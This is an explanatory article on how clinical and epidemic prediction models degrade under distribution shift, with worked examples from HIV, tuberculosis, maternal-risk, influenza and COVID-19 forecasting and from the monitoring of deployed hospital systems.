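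The score was most likely lower because everyone in the trials was just starting treatment and had little or no visit history. The model relied heavily on how often patients had been late before, and half of the PREDICT patients had already been on treatment for more than five years. The trials also recorded travel time, employment and whether patients had told anyone about their HIV status, but adding such questions raised the AUROC only from 0.603 to 0.614. A survey at enrolment probably can't make up for a missing visit history.

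Some broad patterns held in both datasets. Adolescent boys and young men who came on time had low interruption rates (10% in PREDICT and 7% in the trials), while those returning after an earlier interruption had high rates (31% and 40%). But a model that predicted 31% for the returning group would have underestimated its risk in the trials.

In *Historical visit attendance as predictor of treatment interruption* (2023), Esra, Carstens and colleagues refitted a related South African model with data from the COVID-19 pandemic. They also added one input, which made little difference.

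| | Data to March 2020 | Data to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Test visits followed by an interruption | 12% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Sensitivity | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Specificity | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| Share of flagged visits followed by an interruption | 19.7% | 17.5% |

Interruptions had become rarer, and that alone could account for roughly the whole of what Esra and colleagues describe as a moderate decrease in performance. The model was just as good at telling the two groups of visits apart, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, a smaller share of its flags is correct when interruptions are rarer. A new algorithm would not have fixed this. Because the researchers retrained the model, we also can't tell from the table how the pre-pandemic version would have performed if a clinic had kept using it.

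The model's scores also overstate the risk of interruption. Esra and colleagues created an artificial label shift by repeating records of interruptions in the training data until they made up half of all visits. They then flagged any visit with a score above 50%. When 12% of real visits lead to an interruption, the prior-odds correction turns a score of 50% into a risk of 12%. The threshold still works for choosing whom to call, but a nurse who read that score as a 50% chance of interruption would overestimate the risk about fourfold.

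### When the outcome changes its meaning

Patients who started treatment during South Africa's lockdowns were less likely to drop out of care than those who started earlier. Esra and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of clinics switching to longer supplies of drugs to reduce visits.

Changing how often patients have appointments can have a large effect on their yearly risk of interrupting treatment. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of interrupting treatment at each appointment. The chance of at least one interruption in a year is 46% with monthly appointments and 19% with appointments every three months, even if the patient is no more committed to treatment than before. A model trained under the monthly schedule would overestimate the yearly risk under the three-month schedule.

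Moving between clinics causes a different error. South African clinics had no shared patient number, so a person who changed clinics without telling anyone appeared to have stopped treatment. Esra and colleagues cite a study in which 63% of patients were still in care after six years according to national laboratory records, but only 29% according to each clinic's own records. A model trained on clinic records therefore predicts a mixture of stopping treatment and changing clinics. If the proportions differ in a new district, the model's performance can change there even if patients stop treatment at the same rate.

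### The Nigerian deployment

Ogbechie, Fischer Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria*, report that the share of new patients who interrupted treatment fell from 58.6% to 14.2%, and that they integrated a prediction model into the electronic record system. The fall came first, so the model can't have caused it.

Ogbechie and colleagues trained the model on 136,747 people who started treatment in two states between 2005 and early 2021. The interruption rate was 59.3% among people who started before 2017 and 13.2% from October 2019 to February 2021, based on the paper's counts, which don't match the percentages printed beside them. Both periods are in the training data, and the field test began in April 2022.

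The field test was also small. Over 15 weeks, the model scored 25 new patients, with predicted risks between 1.8% and 25.7%. Staff were to give extra support to anyone with a predicted risk of 50% or more, so nobody qualified. The test had no comparison group, and Ogbechie and colleagues say that they could not assess effectiveness.

The earlier fall must have another explanation. In 2016, Nigeria began offering treatment to everyone with HIV, however ill they were, and patients who were less ill when they started had fewer interruptions. Record-keeping also improved. Ijaiya and colleagues, who used the same record system, left out data from before 2017, partly because of its poor quality. Some of the interruptions recorded in the early years may have been refills that nobody entered.

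The field test is still informative about distribution shift. Before it began, Ogbechie and colleagues had tested the model on 1,107 people who started treatment between March and October 2021. The model did well in this temporal validation, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 94%, and 77% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 21% of these people. If the 25 patients in the field test had been similar, the chance of the model flagging none of them would have been about 0.3%.

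The pilot sites may have had lower-risk patients, but missing data could also be responsible. The model's inputs included tuberculosis status, pregnancy and breastfeeding. Tuberculosis status was missing for about half of all patients, and pregnancy status for about half of the women. People with these gaps had more interruptions. Without the three inputs, accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. Only 1% of women had a recorded pregnancy and about 4% of patients had confirmed or suspected tuberculosis, so the recorded values can hardly explain such a large drop. Much of the information in these inputs probably came from whether the values were missing.

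After the model went into the record system, staff entered data more carefully, and the proportion of missing data dropped. That is good for patients, but it would remove a warning sign the model had learned to use. Introducing the model may therefore have caused a measurement shift in its own inputs.

A policy change also made the model less relevant. The model applied only to people given a 30-day supply of drugs, but by 2022 most new patients received a 90-day supply, which is why so few people were eligible for the field test. Recalibration can't solve this problem, because the model would now have to predict a different outcome for a different group of patients.

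To test fairly whether the scores help, researchers would need to randomly assign clinics to receive them or not, and record missed refills the same way in both groups. They would also need many more than 25 patients.

### Ranking, calibration and threshold

When a model does badly in a new programme, the remedy depends on what failed. If the model ranks people poorly by risk, it needs better inputs or local training data. If it ranks them well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough, and this requires far fewer local outcomes than retraining. If the ranking and the predicted risks are both acceptable but the programme flags more or fewer people than its staff can handle, it can move the threshold without changing the model.

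Recalibrating a model can also require new thresholds. Smart Triage is a nine-predictor model for prioritising sick children at hospitals. Researchers built it in Uganda and tested it at two Kenyan hospitals. According to *External Validation of a Paediatric Smart Triage Model*, it still ranked children well but overestimated their risk. Lowering all the risks by the same amount on the logit scale improved calibration, but the hospitals then needed new cut-offs between triage categories.

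Suppose a hospital treats children as urgent when their predicted risk is at least 10%, and recalibration then halves everyone's predicted odds. A child whose predicted risk was 10% now has a predicted risk of 5.3%. If the hospital chose 10% to match its number of beds, it should lower the threshold to 5.3% and treat the same children as urgent as before. If it chose 10% because urgent care is worthwhile only above that risk, it should keep the threshold and treat fewer children as urgent.

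Maskew and colleagues avoid part of this problem by flagging the 10% of visits with the highest scores. This rule gives staff a predictable workload and doesn't depend on calibration. But it still flags 10% of visits if the real risk doubles, so a clinic has to look at outcomes to notice that it needs more staff.

### Thresholds for tuberculosis X-ray software

The choice of threshold matters most for software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The software gives each image a score, and people who score above the threshold have a sputum test, which is slower and more expensive. In its 2021 screening guidelines, the World Health Organization conditionally recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. The organization also helped produce a toolkit for choosing thresholds locally.

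A score threshold for tuberculosis X-ray software that works well in one country can fail in another. People with advanced HIV often have less typical signs of tuberculosis on an X-ray, so the software gives some of them low scores and misses them. People who had tuberculosis in the past can have scarred lungs, which lead to high scores even when they no longer have the disease. And when tuberculosis is rarer, a smaller share of positive results is correct.

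In a hypothetical example of how these effects combine, two districts each screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, using the same software at the same threshold. The software detects 90% of cases in people without HIV and 70% in people with HIV. Among people who do not currently have tuberculosis, it wrongly flags 10% of those who have never had it and 50% of those who have.

| | District A | District B |
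|---|---|---|
| Share of tuberculosis cases with HIV | 10% | 60% |
| Share of healthy people with past tuberculosis | 5% | 20% |
| Cases found, out of 100 | 88 | 78 |
| Healthy people sent for a sputum test | 1,188 | 1,782 |
| Sputum tests per case found | 14.5 | 23.8 |

District B finds fewer cases and needs more tests to do so. A single threshold can't solve both problems, because raising it to save tests would miss even more people with HIV, and lowering it to find more of them would send more people with old scars for testing. If staff ask about past tuberculosis and know people's HIV status, they could use a lower threshold for people with HIV and a higher one for people with scars, though people with both would still be hard to classify.

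A change of X-ray equipment can cause a measurement shift. If a new portable machine raises every score by five points, raising the threshold by five points restores the old results. But if a programme uses both machines with one threshold, people X-rayed on the new machine are more likely to be flagged than equally sick people X-rayed on the old one. The ranking of patients across the whole programme also gets worse, even though the ranking within each machine's patients is as good as before. A new version of the software can have the same effect.

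To set a threshold, a programme needs sputum results from people with low scores as well as high ones. If it tests only people above the current threshold, it can't know how many cases it misses. Testing everyone is expensive, since at a prevalence of 1% it takes about 10,000 tests to find 100 cases. The programme can save money by testing everyone above a low cut-off and a random tenth of those below it, then counting each case found in the second group as ten. The estimate is less precise, because each extra case found among the low scorers adds ten to the total.

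### Maternal risk models

*Maternal Risk Prediction Models in Africa*, a scoping review, found that most such models used past records from health facilities and that few had been externally validated across different settings. Facility records leave out women who give birth at home, so a model may be least reliable for women with the poorest access to care.

Interest in these tools is growing faster than the evidence for them. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation and the telecoms company MTN launched a $25 million partnership to bring an AI maternal health platform to 500,000 Nigerian women by 2030 (Gioino, 2026, *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*).

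A model built on data from many countries may still be externally validated in a rich one. *Machine learning enabled maternal risk assessment* (Montgomery-Csoban, 2024) describes a model that predicts death or severe complications within two days in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure. The model was built on data from 8,843 women in 11 low-, middle- and high-income countries, but the external validation used 2,901 women at two hospitals in south-east England. Good results there would not show that the model works in a district hospital with fewer laboratory tests.

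The model defines its risk categories by likelihood ratios, which pure label shift leaves unchanged. A hospital where complications are more or less common can therefore keep the categories and recalculate the risk in each from its own complication rate. For example, a category with a likelihood ratio of 10 means a risk of 71% where 20% of women have severe complications, and 17% where 2% do.

Researchers trained a model on Asian benchmark datasets to identify high-risk pregnancies from age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. They then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, measuring ranking and calibration separately. The study appeared in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, and Yesil (2026) summarises it in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*.

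| | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |

The AUROC of 0.865 was still good, and higher than that of any of the South African HIV models, although Yesil describes it as having collapsed. The loss of calibration was much worse. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies among women with similar predictions, rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points, so the predicted risks were close to useless for deciding whom to refer. Simple recalibration helped, as did using logistic regression instead of the more complex combination of models.

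Recalibration can't undo the loss in ranking accuracy, though. If a clinic accepts false alarms for 20% of low-risk women, the model now misses about 25 of every 100 high-risk women instead of 4. The AUROC in Nigeria depended on the source of the training data, at 0.920 for models trained on one public collection and 0.816 for those trained on another. A programme could reasonably choose the better source after seeing these results, but it would then need to test the chosen model on new Nigerian records.

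Part of the drop may come from the definition of high risk. If clinicians assign the label using the same blood pressure and glucose readings that the model receives, the model can reach a very high internal AUROC just by learning their rule. If Nigerian clinicians used a different rule, the model would score lower there even if it were no worse at predicting actual complications.

The model did worst in the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where its AUROC was 0.581 and it flagged two-thirds of the women who were not high-risk. Yesil treats this group as diabetic, but being in the top third of a sample doesn't mean a woman has diabetes. A lower AUROC is also expected among women with similar blood glucose, because it is one of the model's main inputs.

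The false alarms are a more serious problem. A higher threshold for this group would reduce them, but it would also miss many of the high-risk women if the ranking really is this poor. The group has only about 127 women, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.430 to 0.732. The hospitals would need more records from women with high glucose to find out whether a new threshold is enough or the model needs retraining.

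## Scored forecasts of influenza and COVID-19

In an epidemic forecasting hub, teams submit predictions for the next few weeks in a set format by a deadline, and the organisers score them once the real figures are reported. The outcomes can't leak into a model's inputs because they haven't happened yet, and teams can't quietly drop forecasts that turned out badly.

Most of the hospital models in earlier sections stayed the same while conditions changed. Forecasting teams, by contrast, can refit their models every week on the latest data, so an out-of-date model is a poor explanation for their failures. The scores alone don't show why the forecasts failed, because teams differ in their data, methods and staff all at once.

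### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was an early model whose estimates outsiders could check as they came out. It used internet searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The CDC already published this figure from doctors' reports, but typically about two weeks late.

Google's engineers built Google Flu Trends by selecting, from 50 million search terms, the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates and so few data points, some terms will match by chance or because they are also seasonal. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with influenza because both happen in winter. The engineers removed such terms by hand. The model missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season, and Google revised the model that year.

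The revised model overestimated flu instead. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the model's estimates were more than double CDC's figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. Their average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple model that used only CDC's earlier reports and the time of year. Adding Google's estimates to the simple model reduced its error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

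Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to Google's search engine than on the common explanation that news coverage had frightened healthy people into searching for influenza. They accept that news coverage may have contributed, but the overestimates had lasted for two years, and the model had performed adequately during earlier scares. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could produce more influenza searches from the same number of ill people, which would be a measurement shift.

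The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for influenza treatments and for ways to tell influenza from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders couldn't test the explanation directly.

Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze responded by arguing for Twitter as a data source. Lazer and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Twitter* (2014), that the problems were not inherent to big data. Google had announced further changes to the model in October 2013, but Lazer's group titled its follow-up on the 2013–14 season *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

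### The weighted interval score

Google Flu Trends gave one number for each week. Forecasting hubs also ask for a range of possible values, because a hospital that expects 100 admissions needs to know whether 190 is plausible. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to score such forecasts with the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

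Suppose a forecast gives an interval from l to u that should contain the true value y with probability 1 − α. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05. The interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

The first term penalises wide intervals, and the second penalises outcomes that fall outside the interval. The penalty for a miss is larger when the forecaster claimed more certainty. Each unit of distance from the interval adds 4 points for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval.

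The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median forecast m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. For example, two teams both give a median forecast of 100 hospital admissions, with different intervals around it:

| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | Score if there are 110 admissions | Score if there are 190 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
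| Narrow | 80–120 | 50–150 | 7 | 67 |
| Wide | 60–140 | 0–200 | 12 | 48 |

With 190 admissions, the narrow forecast's median is off by 90, which contributes 45. Its 50% interval scores 40 + 4 × 70 = 320 and contributes a quarter of that, or 80. Its 95% interval scores 100 + 40 × 40 = 1,700 and contributes 42.5. The total is 167.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 67.

The narrow forecast scores 5 points better than the wide one in a calm week and 19 points worse in a surge. If every week were one of these two types, the wide forecast would have the better average score whenever surges made up more than about 21% of weeks.

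The score is proper, so teams get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. CDC's influenza challenge used an improper score until 2018–19. That score gave credit for probability placed on values near the true one, so a team could sometimes gain by submitting a forecast it didn't believe.

The weighted interval score is in the same units as the data, so it is usually higher in large outbreaks and large states. Evaluators therefore often report a relative score, which compares a model with a simple baseline and adjusts for missing forecasts. The usual baseline predicts that next week's count will equal last week's, with intervals based on how much counts have changed in the past. A relative score below 1 means that the model did better than the baseline.

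A model can have a low relative score and still produce unreliable intervals, because the baseline may have done badly too. Evaluators check reliability separately with prediction interval coverage, the share of observed values that fall inside the intervals.

### The COVID-19 case forecasts

CDC and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a consortium of research teams, began collecting forecasts of reported cases in July 2020. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. About 97% were for individual counties. These forecasts amount to far fewer than 9.7 million independent tests, because one national wave affects thousands of county forecasts at once and the period included only a few waves.

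In the detailed results, only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline at state level and 11 did so nationally, although most forecasts beat it according to the abstract.

Most of the intervals were much too narrow. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the 95% intervals of the hub's combined forecast contained fewer than half of the states' case counts, even one week ahead. The share also fell below half as the Delta wave grew in 2021 and again as Omicron spread that December. CDC then stopped publishing the case forecasts. In the last set it published, the reported counts fell outside the 95% intervals in most places, at every horizon from one to four weeks.

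Judging forecasts by phase is slightly unfair, because Lopez and colleagues identified the phases afterwards. Even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals miss 5% of the time, and the misses tend to come when cases change unexpectedly. But this effect is limited, because even if growth weeks made up a quarter of the total and contained every miss, coverage in those weeks would still be 80%. The intervals were also too narrow over the whole period. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the observed counts at any geographic scale.

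One model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% prediction intervals that contained at least 90% of observed values at every scale. It combined three machine learning models, which its developers weighted by hand each week. However, the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model was never tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

Lopez and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the weeks that had revised counts or implausible jumps, and their main results hardly changed. Errors in the records are therefore unlikely to explain the poor scores. A gradual measurement shift could still have contributed, because the definition of a reported case changed over time and between states, and many people began testing at home.

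### Why forecasts failed at turning points

Most short-term forecasts continue a recent trend in some way, and small differences in the growth rate compound. Suppose a county has 1,000 cases a week and growth has been 20% a week. If that growth continues, the county will have about 2,070 cases a week after four weeks. If cases start falling by 20% a week instead, it will have about 410. A forecast that continues the old trend will then be about five times the actual number.

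In the Forecast Hub, teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as predicting growth if its whole 50% interval was above the latest count. Such forecasts were more common in weeks that turned out to be peaks than in weeks of continued growth, so the models tended to predict growth too late.

Better curve fitting can't fully solve this problem. Several weeks of slowly rising cases can come before a plateau or the arrival of a much more contagious variant. The variant causes a concept shift that the case counts don't reveal in advance. Changes in people's behaviour in response to an epidemic cause the same difficulty. Only 3 of the 26 models in the evaluation assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

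Forecasts of deaths did better than forecasts of cases, and most teams beat the baseline. People usually test positive some time before they die, so reported cases are an early signal of deaths as long as testing is stable. Case forecasts have no comparable signal.

The flat baseline never predicts growth or decline, but it beat most models during both because its intervals were wider. Much of the models' poor performance therefore came from overconfidence, which is easier to correct than a failure to foresee a variant. For example, some methods widen the intervals after recent errors. But very wide intervals do little to help a hospital decide how many nurses to hire.

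Forecasts were also worse for small counties than for large ones, even relative to the baseline. Chance matters more when numbers are small, because one nursing home outbreak can double a small county's weekly count.

### Ensembles and shared errors

The hub's main ensemble took the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile. It was more reliable than nearly all of its members. Only the ensemble and LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. A second ensemble, which gave more weight to models with good recent scores, did not improve on the median, perhaps because there was too little history for choosing the weights.

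Averaging works best when models make different mistakes. If N models have errors of the same typical size, with no consistent bias and an average correlation of ρ, then

error of the average / error of one model = √[1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

With 28 independent models, the average would have only 19% of a single model's error. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, calculated the correlations between the errors of a selection of the hub's case models and found an average of about 0.60. At that correlation, 5 models reduce the error to 82% of a single model's, 28 models to 78%, and 1,000 models to 77%. (Dudley and Eisenberg's own illustration divides the error by 28 instead of by its square root, which exaggerates what independence could achieve.)

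The models formed a few groups with very similar errors. With four groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.91. Most teams used the same surveillance data and a small range of methods, so the ensemble contained fewer independent forecasts than it had members.

Some of the correlation between forecast errors would remain even if the teams shared nothing, because every forecast is compared with the same observed value. An unexpected jump in cases makes them all too low by a similar amount. More varied models could reduce errors from shared methods, but not errors from an event nobody could foresee. This is why the ensemble failed along with its members when Omicron arrived.

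For COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and November 2021, the ensemble's average error was 66% of the baseline's, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model. Dudley and Eisenberg treat the ensemble's one-point lead over the best model as disappointing. But nobody knew in advance which of the 28 models would be best, so a health department choosing one could easily have ended up with an error closer to 87% of the baseline's.

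### A decade of FluSight

CDC has run its influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons, up to 2024–25. No type of model was consistently the best. In the six seasons before the pandemic, statistical models generally did better than both machine learning models and mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads. In the four seasons from 2021–22, the types did not differ consistently. CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

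Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, although the association was statistically significant in only four seasons. This may be because teams improve with experience or because teams with poor results are more likely to drop out.

The two groups of seasons are not directly comparable because the target changed. Teams first predicted the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness. COVID-19 causes similar symptoms and changed when people went to the doctor, so the same percentage no longer corresponded to the same amount of influenza. To address this measurement shift, CDC changed the target to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The new target was clearer, but the teams had little past data on it.

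*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) gives detailed results for the first two seasons with the new target:

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that beat the baseline | 6 of 23 | 12 of 18 |
| Ensemble's rank | 2nd | 5th |
| Ensemble's relative score | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble's 95% coverage, 1 week ahead | 89% | 86% |
| Ensemble's 95% coverage, 4 weeks ahead | 83% | 78% |
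| Lowest coverage in any week, 1 week ahead | 75% | 29% |
| Lowest coverage in any week, 4 weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

Influenza returned unusually early in autumn 2022 and rose steeply in October and November. Coverage of the ensemble's one-week-ahead prediction intervals was lowest that November. Yet the ensemble's relative score was better that season than in the previous one, because the baseline did even worse. A planner looking only at the relative score would have missed that the intervals failed when admissions were rising fastest.

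It is also hard to pick the best model in advance. The mechanistic model MOBS-GLEAM, for example, was slightly worse than the baseline in 2021–22, with a relative score of 1.02, but ranked first in 2022–23, with 0.61. The ensemble's performance varied much less between states than that of the individual models.

CDC continued to publish the ensemble's forecasts in 2025–26, as its page *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) shows. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University posted running scores for dozens of models during the season in *Recent scores* (2026). Mid-season scores are provisional, since hospitals can still correct their reports and the weeks that are hardest to forecast may still be ahead.

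Europe has had a similar hub, RespiCast, since 2023. It covers 26 countries, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026).

### CDC's outlook for 2025–26

CDC also publishes an outlook before each winter, based on expert judgement and models of hypothetical scenarios rather than on weekly forecasts with stated probabilities. In August 2025, CDC expected the combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a common respiratory virus) to be within 20% of the previous winter's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports a combined peak of 16.6 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, which was 15% below the previous winter's 19.5 and therefore within the predicted range.

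In its outlook, CDC expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous winter's, but it fell by more than half, from 4.2 to 2.0. The RSV peak fell 23%, from 3.9 to 3.0, which CDC describes as approximately 20% and counts as consistent with the outlook. RSV also peaked in late February, much later than usual. The combined prediction held despite these errors, largely because influenza accounted for most admissions in the peak week.

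CDC's two COVID-19 scenarios differed in whether a new variant would partly escape existing immunity. No such variant became common. The modelling overestimated the size of the peak but predicted its timing to within about a week. CDC suggests several possible reasons for the low peak, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder variants and less testing or reporting in hospitals. All three would lower the recorded peak, but only the last would be a measurement shift.

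Each season has only one combined peak, and the outlook's "within 20%" had no probability attached. An outlook, whether correct or not, is therefore much weaker evidence than a season of scored forecasts.

### Newer models on old data

Recent research has focused on time series foundation models, which developers pretrain on data from many fields, such as traffic and retail sales. Most of the evidence on how well they forecast epidemics is retrospective.

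*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, from COVID-19 and influenza to dengue and measles. Two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest errors overall. TimesFM ranked first for the longest forecasts and Chronos-2 for shorter ones, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Their lead was less consistent on short series with many zeros, and older machine learning methods often did better on mosquito-borne diseases, which tend to have sudden outbreaks.

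The naive model, which repeats the last value, had the highest typical error in EpiCastBench, whereas a similar baseline beat most models in the COVID-19 hub. One likely reason is that EpiCastBench scores only single-number forecasts, while the hub's baseline did well because of its wide prediction intervals. Without intervals, EpiCastBench also can't show whether foundation models would be less overconfident in a surge.

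Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 deep learning models on influenza-like illness in ten American regions. They also scored single-number forecasts, using the mean squared error. Some of their results were:

| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | Average over 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore (combines several pretrained models) | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |
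| PatchTST, pretrained on influenza admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| PatchTST, no pretraining | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| Chronos-T5-base | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| TimeLLM (adapts a language model) | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| ARIMA (a standard statistical method) | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |

The newer models were slightly more accurate than ARIMA one week ahead and much more accurate four weeks ahead. Jafari and colleagues developed the best-performing model, MultiFoundationCore, themselves, so an independent test would be valuable. Its design prevented them from testing it on regions missing from the training data. In such regions, PatchTST's error one week ahead rose from 0.127 to 0.166.

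Chronos did poorly in Jafari and colleagues' study, while its successor did very well in EpiCastBench. The newer version may simply be better, but the comparisons also differed. Jafari and colleagues trained the other models on about twenty years of local influenza data and used Chronos without local training. Panja and colleagues left the competing models mostly at their default settings, and some of their datasets had fewer than 100 time points. A pretrained model is likely to be most useful to a programme with little data and no specialist to tune a model.

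Forecasters can also cope with a short history without pretraining. Jafari and colleagues had only about three seasons of data on influenza admissions. Among the models that used those data alone, a very small neural network did best, ahead of PatchTST and the language-model approach.

In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) divided historical records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, tested 11 models on them and scored the models' prediction intervals. Relatively simple neural networks were the most robust overall, but statistical methods were slightly better before the peak, when forecasts matter most for preparation.

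### How hindsight flatters a model

The outbreaks in *IDOBE* are in one respect easier to forecast than those a health department faces, because Adiga and colleagues identified them from the complete curve and discarded any that lasted less than eight weeks. A forecaster who sees cases rise for two weeks doesn't know whether an outbreak is starting or the rise will fade, and the eight-week minimum excludes many of the rises that fade.

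Pretrained models raise a further problem because their training data can overlap with the test data. All 40 datasets in EpiCastBench end by May 2024, and most come from public sources. Chronos-2 appeared in 2025, so its developers could have unintentionally included some of these series, or related ones from the same weeks, in its pretraining data. Even without overlap, researchers designing a model today know that COVID-19 came in waves and can choose inputs and settings accordingly.

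Revised data are a more ordinary source of false confidence. For the week ending 27 December 2025, CDC first gave an influenza hospitalisation rate of 8.4 per 100,000, as Respiratory Therapy reported. By mid-January, CDC had raised that week's rate to 12.6, according to an update reposted on the forum FluTrackers. CDC's later evaluation of its outlook gives 13.3, which is 58% higher than the first figure.

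That week turned out to be the peak of the season. On 8 January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the season to peak at 10.7, according to the site's *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026), but the true rate had already passed that level. A researcher who now tests a model on the final data would give it 13.3 as the latest value, which is a large and unfair advantage over those forecasters.

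The advantage a model gains from being tested on corrected data depends on the data source. In the FluSight evaluation for 2022–23, 83% of the updates to weekly admissions changed a state's count by fewer than 10. Jafari and colleagues avoided this advantage by giving each model the data as they stood on the forecast date, which is possible only where someone has saved the old versions. EpiCastBench takes its data from public repositories and earlier studies, which generally hold the corrected figures.

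A live challenge removes all of these advantages, and the 2026–27 influenza season is a demanding one to forecast. By mid-October, the cumulative hospitalisation rate in the United States was 2.1 per 100,000, the highest for that point in the season since at least 2010–11, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Researchers have linked the early start to a mutation in the H1N1 virus that may help it evade existing immunity. If they are right, models trained on earlier seasons face a concept shift and must forecast during it using first-reported data.

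## Deployed models followed over time

An external validation usually gives one score for one period. Researchers who follow a model month by month in daily use can see when its performance starts to fall and what else changed at the time. They have done this for four systems used in hospitals that nobody updated, and for a model of overdose deaths in Rhode Island whose developers updated it every few months.

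### Four unchanged hospital systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after clinicians began using them. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded systems if the organisation retrained them or changed their alert thresholds, so any change in performance had to come from the patients, the staff or the data.

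The table gives each measure for three periods in turn: validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the months after that.

| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B | Sepsis in the next 6–12 hours | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
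| C | Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT or MRI scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

A slope of 0.71 means that System A's predictions had become too extreme. With an intercept of zero, patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have a true risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% would have a true risk of about 11%.

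But the intercept had also fallen, to −0.36. If Kopanitsa estimated the slope and intercept in one regression, the true risks were about 65% and 8%. If the intercept comes from a separate regression with the slope held at 1, as is usual, System A overestimated high risks by even more. System A puts patients above a threshold on a list for the ward team to review, so many of the patients on that list would have been less ill than their scores implied.

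In the first six months, the AUROC of Systems A and B fell by only 0.01, while their slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed little. When Kopanitsa ended the early period after three months instead, the average slope across the four systems had already fallen by 0.08.

However, the two measures are partly linked. Both AUROC and the slope fall when a model's inputs become less informative but its predictions stay just as spread out. By a standard approximation that assumes bell-shaped scores, System A's drop in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78 would by itself reduce the slope to about 0.85, accounting for roughly half of its fall to 0.71.

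System D is an exception to the pattern of calibration failing first. Its AUROC fell the most of the four systems, by 0.07, and its calibration slope fell the least. A hospital that monitored only the slope would have underestimated the model's decline.

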